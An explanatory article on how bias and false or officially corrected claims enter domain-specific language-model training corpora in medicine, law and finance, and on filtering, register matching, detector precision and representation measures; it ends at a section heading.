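# Bias and misinformation in domain-specific training data for language models: detection, correction and disclosure

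## How specialised training text is assembled and how errors and imbalance enter it

A large language model is a program that estimates which word or piece of a word is likely to come next in a passage. By repeating this step, it can produce an answer, a summary or a whole document. Developers train it by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions improve. Hospitals, law firms and banks want models that perform better on their own subjects, so developers often train a general model further on a domain-specific corpus, which is a body of text from one field, such as medicine or law.

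Flaws in a specialised training corpus can end up in the answers that a doctor or lawyer receives. The text may overrepresent some groups, places and periods. It may also contain claims that are false or that a journal or legislature has since withdrawn. People often call both problems "bias", but they need different remedies.

### From a general model to a specialist one

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model practises predicting the next word in a very large general collection of web pages, computer code, mathematics and scientific writing. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it used 32 trillion tokens for the smaller of its two V4 models and 33 trillion for the larger. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives 7.1 trillion for an open model from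 the same year.

Continued pretraining trains a model further on new text, usually from one field. The model learns to predict each token in journal articles or court judgments, for example, from the tokens before it, without anyone writing questions or marking answers. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, training adjusts the parameters to raise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The formula has no term for truth, so training raises the probability of false sentences just as it does for true ones. It also gives every token the same weight, so a court that supplies thirty times as much text as another contributes thirty times as many terms to the sum.

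The amount of specialised text varies widely. *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025) describes a corpus of 400 million tokens. *Advancing Financial Engineering with Foundation Models* (2025), a survey of the same field, puts the usual figure above 100 billion and notes that the cost leaves such work mostly to industry laboratories. Even 100 billion tokens is about 0.3 per cent of DeepSeek's general text. Developers commonly mix in some general text because a model trained only on case law, for example, may lose other abilities, an effect called catastrophic forgetting.

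Training on example questions and answers, or instruction tuning, comes after that. Each item pairs an instruction x with an approved response y, and training raises log p(y | x), the probability of that response given that instruction. Financial sets often hold 30,000 to 150,000 items, according to the same survey, though one has more than 1.5 million. *Lingdan-V2* (2026), the report on a model for traditional Chinese medicine, lists 16.62 billion tokens of continued pretraining and nearly 6.9 million direct-answer items, which average only about 180 tokens apiece. ("Fine-tuning" is the looser term: it covers any further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset, and so includes both continued pretraining and instruction tuning.)

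### What the corpora contain

Me-LLaMA, a medical model built on Meta's general model LLaMA 2, went through continued pretraining and then instruction tuning. For the pretraining, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Me-LLaMA*, combined more than 3 million full articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journals, with more than 15 million abstracts from the index PubMed. They added clinical notes from MIMIC, a set of hospital records with the patients' identities removed, and some general text to keep the model from forgetting what it had already learned. The data totalled 129 billion tokens, with research literature, notes and general text in the ratio 15:1:4. If the ratio counts tokens, there were roughly 97 billion tokens of literature, 6 billion of notes and 26 billion of general text. The model was then tuned on 214,595 instruction items. Most of what it learned about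 medicine therefore came from what researchers chose to publish, and a small part came from what doctors wrote at work.

Some legal corpora mix documents with very different legal authority. In *LegalMidm*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe a Korean legal model whose training data includes 534 million tokens of statutes and judicial precedents, 169 million of legal questions and answers from the web platform Naver, 41 million of parallel English and Korean legal text, 19 million from textbooks for certification exams, and 10 million of opinions and editorials from a legal newspaper. They added 1.57 billion tokens of general Korean web text to this total of about 773 million. Next-word prediction treats statutes and editorials alike, although only statutes bind courts. Other legal corpora contain only judgments, such as the 8.3 million US court opinions (about 13 billion words) used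 in *Legal Domain Adaptation of Modern BERT Models* (2026).

In finance, the largest collection of company filings is probably BeanCounter, built by Siyan Wang and Bradford Levy at the University of Chicago's business school. It holds 159 billion tokens of annual reports, quarterly reports and other disclosures dating back to 1996 from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database. According to Chicago Booth's *Specialized Data Could Improve AI*, less than 0.1 per cent of the text appears in datasets drawn from Common Crawl, the standard archive of the open web, and the law requires companies to keep these documents accurate. A company that misinforms in a filing risks legal consequences. The Chinese model in *FinBERT2* (2025) was trained on 32 billion tokens, half of them from analysts' reports and another 9.6 billion from financial news sites and social media, where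 someone who posts a rumour about a company usually risks very little.

### A fault of proportion and a fault of truth

Representation bias is a mismatch between how often a group, place, period or view appears in a corpus and how often it appears in a stated reference population. The MIMIC notes can have this bias even if every one of them is accurate. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), which builds a test from the MIMIC-IV release, reports that all the patients in that release attended one large academic hospital in Boston, roughly between 2008 and 2019, and that a large share of the data comes from intensive care. The collection overrepresents emergency and intensive care compared with everyone that hospital treats, and the imbalance is much larger if the reference population is the patients of a rural clinic in another country.

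Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that data representative of Boston may not suit Indianapolis, and that data from Boston thirty years ago may not suit the city today. Ordinary selection bias means that the distribution of the training data differs from the true one. Representation bias, in their sense, can occur even when the two match, because a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population also makes up 5 per cent of a perfect sample, and that may be too few examples for a model to learn from. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, use the term differently, for cases where social groups are "not equally represented".

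Whether a corpus counts as imbalanced can depend on the standard used to judge it. In the Turkish legal corpus of *Mecellem Models* (2026), decisions of the Court of Cassation, which hears civil and criminal appeals, supply 3.43 billion tokens, while those of the Council of State, the highest administrative court, supply 0.11 billion, a ratio of about 31 to 1. The imbalance is gross if the courts should have equal shares, but it might be mild or absent if the shares should reflect what each court issues, and one would have to count their decisions to know. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) observes that nobody can show that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. The choice of standard is also not purely technical. Women held 5 per cent of chief executive posts in the Fortune 500 in 2018, and Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search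 for "CEO" should reproduce that figure, which counting alone cannot settle.

Unlike imbalance, a false claim can be a single sentence, whatever its share of the corpus, and identifying it takes an authority or evidence. Law offers the clearest cases, because a legislature's repeal settles whether a provision is still in force. *Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) removed repealed provisions from a collection of 1,083 acts because they would present void law as current. Its system looks up passages when a user asks a question, but a repealed provision would also mislead a model trained on it. The collection keeps colonial-era statutes because they are still in force. Medicine is seldom so clear. A journal can retract an article, but most medical claims rest on studies that later studies may overturn.

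An imbalance in the source can become a factual error when a qualifier is lost. Suppose, for example, that most patients with a certain infection at the Boston hospital need intensive care. An author reports this correctly, but a later summary leaves out the words "at this hospital", and the claim is now false for a village doctor's patients. Suresh and Guttag describe a closely related problem, aggregation bias, in which one model improperly combines distinct populations. In their medical example, men and women with similar underlying conditions show different symptoms and fare differently. Errors caused by lost qualifiers are hard to catch because a fact-checker who looks up the original study will find support for the claim, and a count of patients by hospital will reveal the skew but not which sentence is wrong.

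A remedy for one of these faults may do nothing for the other. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector fails too often on women. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. A colleague tries the same remedy on a program that rates job candidates, but gathering more records of women does not help because the program learns from flawed human ratings, and the new records contain the same kind of ratings.

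### How the faults get in

Much of the imbalance begins with the choice of sources, which often follows convenience. The statute collection in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) covers six acts and three schedules because those carry the most weight in the Bangladesh bar examination, and its makers say that it is not the whole of the country's law. The 400-million-token finance corpus uses the first 1,000 companies on a government list. An Italian medical corpus, in *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), takes its theses from a single university, Padua. The makers of the Turkish legal corpus left out any document whose licence terms were unclear. Even routine cleaning shifts the proportions. The team with 8.3 million US opinions discarded those shorter than 500 tokens, which removes a court's briefest rulings along with the junk. The underlying supply of data is also uneven.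 *AtlasNLP* (2026), a catalogue of language datasets of every kind, found that five countries (the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany) account for 36.4 per cent of the links between a dataset and a country, while 39 of 197 countries have none.

Text that was accurate when it was collected can become wrong later, as when a law is repealed. *HUKUKBERT* (2026) describes a Turkish legal corpus that draws on a government site holding both current legislation and repealed regulations. *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) found that most medical training sets are rarely updated, with PubMed the exception. Company filings also go out of date, but each is dated, so a developer can at least ask whether a figure was correct at the time.

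Instruction items can contain the errors of the people who write them. Twelve people (six law graduates, four legal professionals and two attorneys) took part in building about 16,000 items for LegalMidm. If they had shared the work evenly, each would have handled more than 1,300, and one person's misreading of a provision could recur in many of them. Labels that stand in for something else can introduce subtler errors. In an example from Suresh and Guttag, the painkillers a doctor prescribed are a poor measure of a patient's pain, and any habit of under-treating some patients enters the data.

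Language models increasingly write the training text. Besides the human items, Jang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate questions and answers from Korean statutes, and kept a pair only if the passage it cited appeared word for word in the source. That check catches invented provisions but not real ones wrongly applied. Okochi, Sim and Okada (2026), in *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs*, assembled 1.44 million items for Japanese finance, using one language model, gpt-oss-120b, both to write the material and to judge its quality. The model may well fail to detect its own mistakes. The dataset is large, at 9.5 billion tokens, about twelve times the size of all the legal text in LegalMidm. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) describes continued pretraining on a wholly synthetic corpus intended to convey official clinical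 guidelines. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Data Trail*, warn that biases can pass from one model to the next in this way, and that this adds a second layer of uncertainty about unknown sources.

Developers also copy datasets from one another, usually without the accompanying documentation. The articles in Me-LLaMA's training data came from the Pile, a general collection that *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) dates to 2020, four years before the medical model. If a journal had retracted one of those articles in 2022, the copy would have remained unchanged. The composition table for the Chinese medical model lists 3.65 billion tokens, 22 per cent of the corpus, under the single heading "Open-source public data". Hohensinner and colleagues note that datasets also change through editing and that earlier versions may become inaccessible, so a later user may be unable to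 find out what an earlier one removed or added.

Finally, some people plant false text on purpose, which is called data poisoning. How easily they can do this depends on the source. Anyone can publish a web page for a crawler to collect, whereas a securities regulator's archive takes documents from companies that are legally responsible for them. How much poisoned text a model can take in before its answers change has to be tested by experiment.

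### Four responses

Proposed remedies fall into roughly four groups. Filtering uses a rule, a classifier or a human reviewer to remove bad documents or passages before training begins. It suits repealed statutes and retracted articles, if someone can find them, but it cannot add data on patients whom nobody recorded. Reweighting keeps the documents and changes how much each one counts, either by sampling it more or less often or by scaling its contribution to the training objective. It addresses proportion but not accuracy. A third approach leaves the corpus largely alone and corrects the model's answers, for instance by giving the model the current statute when a user asks a question. The fourth is disclosure, in which developers publish what text they used so that outsiders can look for faults the developers missed or had no reason to seek. A developer could do all four at once, but people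 disagree about which deserve the effort and whether the law should require disclosure.

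## The case for finding and removing false text before training

People who favour filtering argue that a model cannot repeat a claim it was never trained on. If a developer deletes a retracted article from the corpus, nobody has to catch its findings in the answers the model later gives to doctors. Correcting answers, by contrast, never ends, because users keep asking questions and each new phrasing could let the error through.

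The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that removed a whole subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered a hazardous area of biology out of a general corpus. A keyword list picked out suspect documents and a small classifier checked only those, so filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training. Models trained on the filtered text knew little about the subject and did no worse on unrelated tests. Attempts to teach it back to them, with up to 300 million tokens of further training, largely failed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge by filtering single tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability just as much and did less damage to other abilities. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, report that fine-tuning can quickly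 undo "unlearning", the removal of knowledge after training, and that filtering the pretraining corpus holds up better.

But these experiments removed true and false text alike, which is easier than removing only the false text. A filter can identify a subject by its vocabulary, but "magnet therapy relieves arthritis" and "magnet therapy does not relieve arthritis" use almost the same words, and a developer wants to delete only the first. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could use the missing knowledge when it was in the prompt, so clean training text does not protect a user who pastes in a false claim. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. If so, filtering is better suited to removing a wrong drug dose than a habit of playing down some patients' pain.

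Filtering out false text can remove errors a model would have copied, but it does not guarantee true answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a proof that the usual training objective leads to a model that makes errors even when the training data contains none. For instance, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in a corpus appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to invent answers for at least 20 per cent of birthdays. Careless deletion could make this worse, since a fact that appeared in three documents might then appear in only one.

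### Restricting the corpus to trusted sources

The approach that takes the least work is to admit only sources with a good record, without searching for false claims. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort documents from Dolma, an open general corpus of about 2.3 trillion tokens, by the kind of website they came from. Documents that supported disputed medical claims came mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research or medical encyclopedias.

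A rule that admitted only journals would exclude most of these documents, but it would also exclude text that a medical model needs. Jia and colleagues tested models on the abbreviations that hospital doctors use in their notes. For the median abbreviation, only a third of the Dolma documents that used it in the right sense were research publications. Patient forums supplied 61 per cent of the documents that used "Abx" for antibiotics. Me-LLaMA, whose training data included hospital notes, expanded 84 per cent of the abbreviations correctly, against 61 per cent for the general model it was built on. Source rules can also discard text by or about minorities.

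Good sources contain errors too, such as misprinted laws and articles that a journal has since withdrawn.

### Matching against official registers

Some institutions publish lists of their own mistakes. Journals retract articles, and the Retraction Watch database collects the retractions. *Retractions Revisited* (Markowitz, 2026) reports that the database held 67,264 records in September 2026. The European Union issues corrigenda, notices that give the correct wording of a passage in a published law. The editors of RFCs, the documents that set the Internet's technical standards, publish errata and mark the confirmed ones as verified.

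Matching a corpus against a list of retractions or corrigenda takes no knowledge of medicine or law. A program can find a retracted article by its identifier, or by its title and year. For a corrigendum, it finds the act and checks whether the passage has the wrong wording or the corrected wording. The developer can then delete the document, replace the passage or attach a note. Replacement suits law better than deletion, because one wrong figure does not justify removing a whole directive.

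Asking a language model is no substitute for checking the register. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three open models, working offline, on the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted articles that had drawn a lot of public attention. The models wrongly classified 82 to 88 per cent of the articles as not retracted, and often gave the wrong reason for the retractions they did identify. When asked to find "clear errors" of method in ordinary published articles, they reported some in 58 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the model and the journal. A model with web access might identify more retractions, but only by looking them up in the register.

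Retraction registers are incomplete. Markowitz needed retracted papers from 2013 onwards and took 23,647 from Retraction Watch, but searching PubMed and the publishers' database Crossref brought the total to 43,261. A register also lists only errors that somebody reported and an institution accepted, so it can't be used to find false claims in sources such as health blogs.

### How many corrected errors remain

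Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, measured how often dataset builders have left such errors in place. The main legal test used EurlexResources, a collection of EU acts that forms part of MultiLegalPile, a training corpus for legal models. Gracia started from 3,847 corrections to single language versions (French, Italian or English) of acts published up to the end of 2021. The act was available in 2,960 cases, and in 2,082 of those a search could tell the wrong wording from the right one. The wrong wording was still there in 1,989 of these, or 95.5 per cent. The errors remain because the collection holds acts as first published, and Gracia found no corrigendum among the 337,204 documents checked.

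Many corrigenda fix trivial slips, so Gracia drew 100 of the uncorrected errors at random and rated them. Forty-six changed the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of the provision. Scope is the most debatable category, and without it the number falls to 20. Twenty-one of the 46 came from acts still in force in October 2026. The French text of a directive on transport workers' hours, for example, required employers to keep records for at least one year instead of two. The Italian text of the database directive had "and" instead of "or" in the phrase "obtaining, verifying or presenting" data, which affects how much a database maker must do to earn protection.

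Gracia searched peS2o, the research-paper part of Dolma, for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, and found about 12,200, nearly one in three. Among health and biology papers, the share was 48 per cent. For 79 per cent of the papers in a checked sample, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Not all of the retracted papers should be counted as false. The retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27 per cent of the matched papers, and paper mills (businesses that sell fake articles) or rigged peer review for 22 per cent. They cited plagiarism for 11 per cent and duplicate publication for 10 per cent, and a plagiarised article may be accurate.

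The same errors have spread across the web. In FineWeb-2, a large open collection of web pages, Gracia found copies of at least 124 of 1,764 corrected EU-law errors, 113 of them on sites other than the EU's own. A sample of the related collection FineWeb contained 60 of 2,321 verified RFC errata, including one that gives the number of a network setting as 51 instead of 53. The RFC count depends heavily on how the errata are dated. Gracia used the date someone reported each erratum, and using the date of its last update leaves only 2 of the 60.

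Gracia separately tested whether models learn the errors, which the evidence so far does not prove. Five models answered 59 questions about serious corrected errors without any documents to consult. They committed to one version in 127 of 295 answers, and 57 of those (45 per cent) were wrong. With so few questions, the true rate could be between 31 and 60 per cent. A model said it did not know in only one answer. Gracia then showed the models both versions side by side and asked which applied. They chose the corrected one 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, and the larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each version carried its date and a label saying whether it was the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly in 99 to 100 per cent of cases and the smallest in 65 per cent. That test is easy because the label almost states the answer,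 and a label in a prompt may work differently from one in training text.

The result that least supports filtering comes from Gracia's comparison of a legal model trained on MultiLegalPile with the general model it was built on. Both are masked language models, which predict hidden words from the words on either side. Gracia scored a passage of words w₁, …, wₙ by hiding each word in turn and adding up log p(wₜ | all the other words), so a higher score means the model treats the passage as more likely. If training on the uncorrected acts had affected the legal model, it should have scored the wrong wording higher more often than the general model did, and Gracia predicted a difference of at least 5 percentage points. Over 1,602 pairs, the legal model scored the wrong wording higher in 53.0 per cent and the general model in 54.6 per cent. This difference is in the opposite direction to the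 prediction and could easily be due to chance. One wrong word in one act may be too little text to matter. The general model may also have been trained on the same acts from the open web, in which case the comparison could not show much.

Gracia registered each step in advance and reports that six controls failed. Most of the controls required a fresh reading of about 30 cases to confirm at least 27. The reading confirmed only 24 for the legal dataset's search rule, so Gracia lengthened the rule, and it then passed with 30 out of 30. The 95.5 per cent therefore rests on a rule that was changed after it failed its control. An attempt to measure how common the errors are on the web failed twice, and Gracia replaced it with the minimum counts above. The matching of retracted papers was correct in only 25 of 30 cases, so Gracia measured its precision on 150 new cases and found 145 correct. Two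 attempts to trace how later papers use retracted ones also failed.

Anthropic's Claude did all the reading and rating, and other sessions of the same model checked the work, so a consistent misreading would go unnoticed. Gracia had planned to have a lawyer review the severity ratings but used ChatGPT and Gemini instead, and both could see Claude's ratings. The only human reviewer was a law student who looked at the examples and a few answers. Gracia is also a co-founder of Loxyn, which develops the measuring instrument and knowledge tools for businesses, and so has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. The lost bets and the null result are some evidence that this interest did not bias the findings. The severity ratings are less reliable than the number of uncorrected passages, which is the most solid finding because anyone can compare the public dataset with the official texts.

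### Judging claims where no register exists

Most text has to be checked claim by claim. The usual procedure splits a document into short statements that each make sense alone, retrieves other passages on the same point, and has a language model judge whether those passages support the statement, refute it or leave it open. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure within a single corpus, counting a statement as inconsistent if any set of passages in the corpus refutes it. Their system flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen Wikipedia facts, and human checkers confirmed 23 of those. From this they estimate that at least 3.3 per cent of the facts in English Wikipedia contradict something else in it.

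The system raised false alarms when it confused people with the same name and when it flagged harmless rounding. It also treated statements about different years as contradictions, an error that would be common in law and medicine, where rules and guidelines change. Even a real contradiction does not show which statement is wrong. And the method finds nothing when the corpus contains only the false version, as in EurlexResources.

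Jia and colleagues instead used outside knowledge. They chose 12 medical claims that the evidence does not support, such as a link between vaccines and autism, and reduced each to a pair of keywords. For each pair, they collected the documents in three open corpora that contained both keywords, took up to 100 in which the keywords were within 200 characters of each other, and had GPT-4o label each as supporting the claim, opposing it or unclear. The support share is s / (s + a), where s is the number of documents that support the claim and a is the number that oppose it. They also estimated the total number of supporting documents by scaling the sample up to the whole corpus. The two measures can differ greatly, as these figures for Dolma show.

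| Keyword pair | Support share | Estimated supporting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy, arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride, cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Vaccines, autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin, COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| Vaccines, microchips | 4% | 330 |

They then asked four general models about the claims. Ten per cent of the answers supported a claim when the question asked neutrally whether there was evidence for it, compared with 31 per cent when the question assumed it was true ("How does X cause Y?"). Medical models built by further training did no better on the neutral questions, where 17 per cent of their answers supported the claim.

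The link between corpus and answers was weak. Jia and colleagues scored each answer 0 for denial, 1 for neutral and 2 for support, and compared the totals with the corpus figures using rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The correlation was 0.28 for the support share and −0.20 for the number of supporting documents. With only 12 claims, a correlation must reach about 0.59 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so neither figure can be distinguished from chance. The support share may matter more than the number of documents. None of the three models with open training data denied the claims about magnets and fluoride, which had the highest shares, even though only about 330 documents in Dolma support the magnet claim.

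If the share does matter, crude filters could do damage. In Dolma, a rule that deleted every document with "vaccines" close to "autism" would remove about two documents that refute a link between them for each one that supports it. A useful filter has to distinguish refutations from supporting documents.

Some detectors look for signs that an article is untrustworthy and don't check its claims. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, trained a classifier on 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and applied it to the titles and abstracts of cancer research. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, added information on the authors, their institutions and the journal. This information improved their predictions of retraction, but it can also count against honest researchers who are not well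 known.

### Wrong answers in question-and-answer sets

Errors in instruction data are probably more harmful for their size, because each item trains the model directly on what to answer. The items are also easier to check in one respect, since someone can usually work out the answer to a question from scratch.

Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, looked for false answers in MedCalc-Bench, a set of about 11,000 questions that ask for a medical risk score based on a patient's notes. Its makers had used GPT-4 to extract the relevant facts from the notes and a script to compute the score. Ye and colleagues first had a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the existing answers to the 1,047 test questions five times each. They counted an answer as a likely error if at least four runs flagged it as wrong,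 and 26.6 per cent met that threshold. They then had the same model answer the questions five times without seeing the originals, and kept an answer if at least four runs agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was close. Comparing these answers with the originals gave an error rate of at least 27.3 per cent. In one item GPT-4 had apparently mistaken haemoglobin for albumin, and some questions had no answer because the notes lacked the necessary facts.

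Doctors were involved only at the end, when three of them worked out answers to 50 questions on which the old and new answers differed most. The new answers matched the doctors' in 37 cases, and the old ones did in 10. The recomputed set is clearly better, but in the 13 cases where it disagreed with the doctors, it would have added a disputed answer to the training data as a correction. The five runs also came from one model, and a vote among them does not correct a mistake that all five make.

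The experiment that followed is among the clearest evidence that cleaning helps. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of the open model Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning, which rewarded each copy for producing answers that matched the stored ones. The copies differed only in whether the stored answers were old or new. On the doctors' 50 questions, which were the most likely to show a difference, the copy trained on the new answers scored 51.9 per cent and the other 38.4 per cent, a gap of 13.5 points. The gap was 8.7 points over 887 test questions, graded by the new answers, and about 1 point on other medical tests.

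It may be unusual for a quarter of the answers to be wrong. In *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) searched 11 datasets that developers can use to train models to avoid harmful content, and found and fixed wrong labels in an average of 6.16 per cent of items.

### Why rare errors defeat good detectors

Errors in 6 or 27 per cent of items are common enough to be worth searching for. False claims in a large corpus may be much rarer, in which case even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 passages are false. A detector with 90 per cent recall would flag 900 of them, but if it also flagged 5 per cent of the 999,000 sound passages, it would produce 49,950 false alarms.

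| | False | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 49,950 | 50,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 949,050 | 949,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged passages that are false, is 900 / 50,850, or 1.8 per cent. If π is the share of all passages that are false, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, precision is rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)). When π is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first, so precision is low. For half the flagged passages to be false, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 per cent, about 55 times lower than its current rate.

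Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because test sets contain so many errors. In *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026) raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 66.9 to 78.5 per cent, close to that of doctors, by improving its instructions. But they used the MEDEC test set, in which 54.4 per cent of the texts contain an error, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025). In the test sets of Chen and colleagues, 22 to 39 per cent of the articles are retracted. Markowitz trained a classifier to recognise fraudulent papers by their language, using equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine ones. It caught 75.1 per cent of the frauds and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of the genuine papers, so about 70 per cent of the papers it flagged were fraudulent.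 If only 2 per cent of all papers were fraudulent, that share would fall below 5 per cent. Markowitz thinks such models are unlikely to work for detecting new frauds.

Automatic deletion could be reasonable even at a precision of 1.8 per cent. In the example, it would cut the share of false passages from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,500, but it would also delete 5 per cent of the sound text. A developer with trillions of tokens might accept that loss. One of the filters that O'Brien and colleagues tried removed 8.4 per cent of all pretraining documents, and they saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Rathi and Radford likewise found that filtering can work despite mislabelled data if there is enough pretraining. A specialised corpus has less text to spare, and might lose its only good account of a rare disease. Nor would the deleted 5 per cent be a random sample, because a detector that compares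 claims with received opinion is likely to flag new findings that overturn it, as well as articles that quote a false claim to refute it.

Human review avoids these losses but is slow. At two minutes a passage, one person would need 1,695 hours, or about 42 working weeks, to read all 50,850 flagged passages, and would find about one error in every 57. If a second detector had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, running it over the flagged passages would leave about 3,300, of which 810 would be false. A reviewer could read those in under three weeks. Two detectors built on similar models will often make the same mistakes, though, so the real gain would be smaller. Reviewers can also start with the passages where an error would do most harm, such as those that give drug doses.

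This arithmetic mostly doesn't apply to register matching, because it looks for a known document or wording instead of estimating whether a claim is true. Gracia's matches of retracted papers were correct in 145 of 150 cases, which is good enough for a program to act on, at least where losing a few sound papers would not matter. Reviewers should use the flags from the example's detector only to decide what to read first.

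## The case for measuring imbalance and reweighting the text

A set of hospital notes can be accurate even if four out of five patients in it belong to one group, and a filter would remove nothing from it. People who favour reweighting argue that most skewed text is likewise true and useful but present in the wrong proportions. They would keep the text and change how much each part counts, because deleting it would also remove medical knowledge that applies to everyone. To reweight the text, a developer has to measure the imbalance and choose a target, and most of the disagreement is about which target to choose.

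### Counting mentions

The simplest measure is the representation ratio, R = c / r, where c is a group's share of the mentions in a corpus and r is its share of a reference population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match, and a ratio of 2 means the group's share of mentions is twice its share of the population.

In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched RedPajama, an open general text collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, for 18 diseases and counted the race terms within 50 words of each mention. Dividing their figures by each group's share of the US population gives these ratios.

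| Group | Share of race mentions | Share of US population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 45.70% | 12.05% | 3.79 |
| White | 37.66% | 57.84% | 0.65 |
| Hispanic | 7.89% | 18.73% | 0.42 |
| Asian | 5.58% | 5.92% | 0.94 |
| Native American | 2.31% | 0.68% | 3.40 |
| Pacific Islander | 0.86% | 0.19% | 4.53 |

The ratios measure how often writers name a race, not how much of the text concerns people of that race, so they do not show that RedPajama has little text about white patients. Only 8 per cent of the disease mentions had a race term nearby, and writers often name a patient's race only when the patient is not white. "Black" is also the name of a colour, so some matches may not refer to race.

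A single score can summarise the imbalance across several groups. Görge and colleagues use the Demographic Representation score, ½ Σ |c − 1/M|, which adds up how far each group's share c is from an equal share among M groups. It is 0 when the groups have equal shares, and with two groups it can reach 0.5. In a general corpus of 50 million tokens they found a score of 0.216 for gender, meaning about 72 per cent of the gendered words were male. The result depends on a list of words for each group, and they had to remove ambiguous ones such as "monk" for Buddhism and "parent" for middle age. The length of the list mattered less, since adding words beyond the 30 most frequent for each gender barely changed the score.

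### Groups and diseases

A corpus can mention two groups equally often and still link one of them to crime or to a particular disease. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures such links:

PMI(g, d) = log₂ [ p(g, d) / (p(g) × p(d)) ]

Here p(g) is the share of passages that mention group g, p(d) is the share that mention disease d, and p(g, d) is the share that mention both. Suppose that 100,000 of 1,000,000 passages mention women, 2,000 mention lupus and 600 mention both. If the two were unrelated, about 200 passages would mention both, so the PMI is log₂ 3, or about 1.6. A PMI of 0 means no link, and each extra point doubles the ratio of actual to expected joint mentions. The same calculation works for occupations in news articles or for nationalities and offences in court judgments. It is unreliable for rare pairs, because when chance predicts only 0.1 joint mentions, a single passage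 that mentions both terms can produce a high score.

The best-known comparison of this kind in medicine, *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024), used raw counts. It searched the Pile, the general collection that also supplied Me-LLaMA's journal articles, for 89 diseases and counted terms for six racial or ethnic groups and three genders within 250 tokens of each mention. White people were the racial group mentioned most often for 87 of the diseases, and men were the gender mentioned most often for 59. *Cross-Care* found consistent official prevalence figures for only 15 of the diseases. In those figures, which give cases per 10,000 people, Indigenous Americans often ranked first.

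This contrast is weaker evidence of bias than it looks because it compares a count with a rate. Suppose a disease affects 800 in every 10,000 Indigenous people and 500 in every 10,000 white people. With the population shares in the table above, there would still be about 53 white patients for each Indigenous one. A corpus that matched American patients exactly would therefore mention white patients most and look biased by this comparison. PMI avoids this problem by adjusting for how often each group appears overall.

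The counts also include phrases such as "white blood cells". Chen and colleagues tried software that could tell these from references to people, but it was too slow for a collection of 825 gigabytes. Hansen and colleagues, whose team overlapped with theirs, found that Black people were mentioned most in RedPajama. The two studies used different corpora and word lists and found different races mentioned most, so a developer should read a sample of the passages before setting training weights from either ranking.

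Chen and colleagues also tested whether models' outputs reflected these counts. They took models trained only on the Pile, measured the probability each gave to sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [Demographic Group] in America", and ranked the groups by that probability. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was close to 0. The models' rankings were usually closer to the corpus than to real prevalence, especially for gender, but the top-ranked race often differed from the one the Pile mentioned most. Such counts are therefore a poor guide to what a particular model has learned about a disease.

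### How clinical notes describe patients

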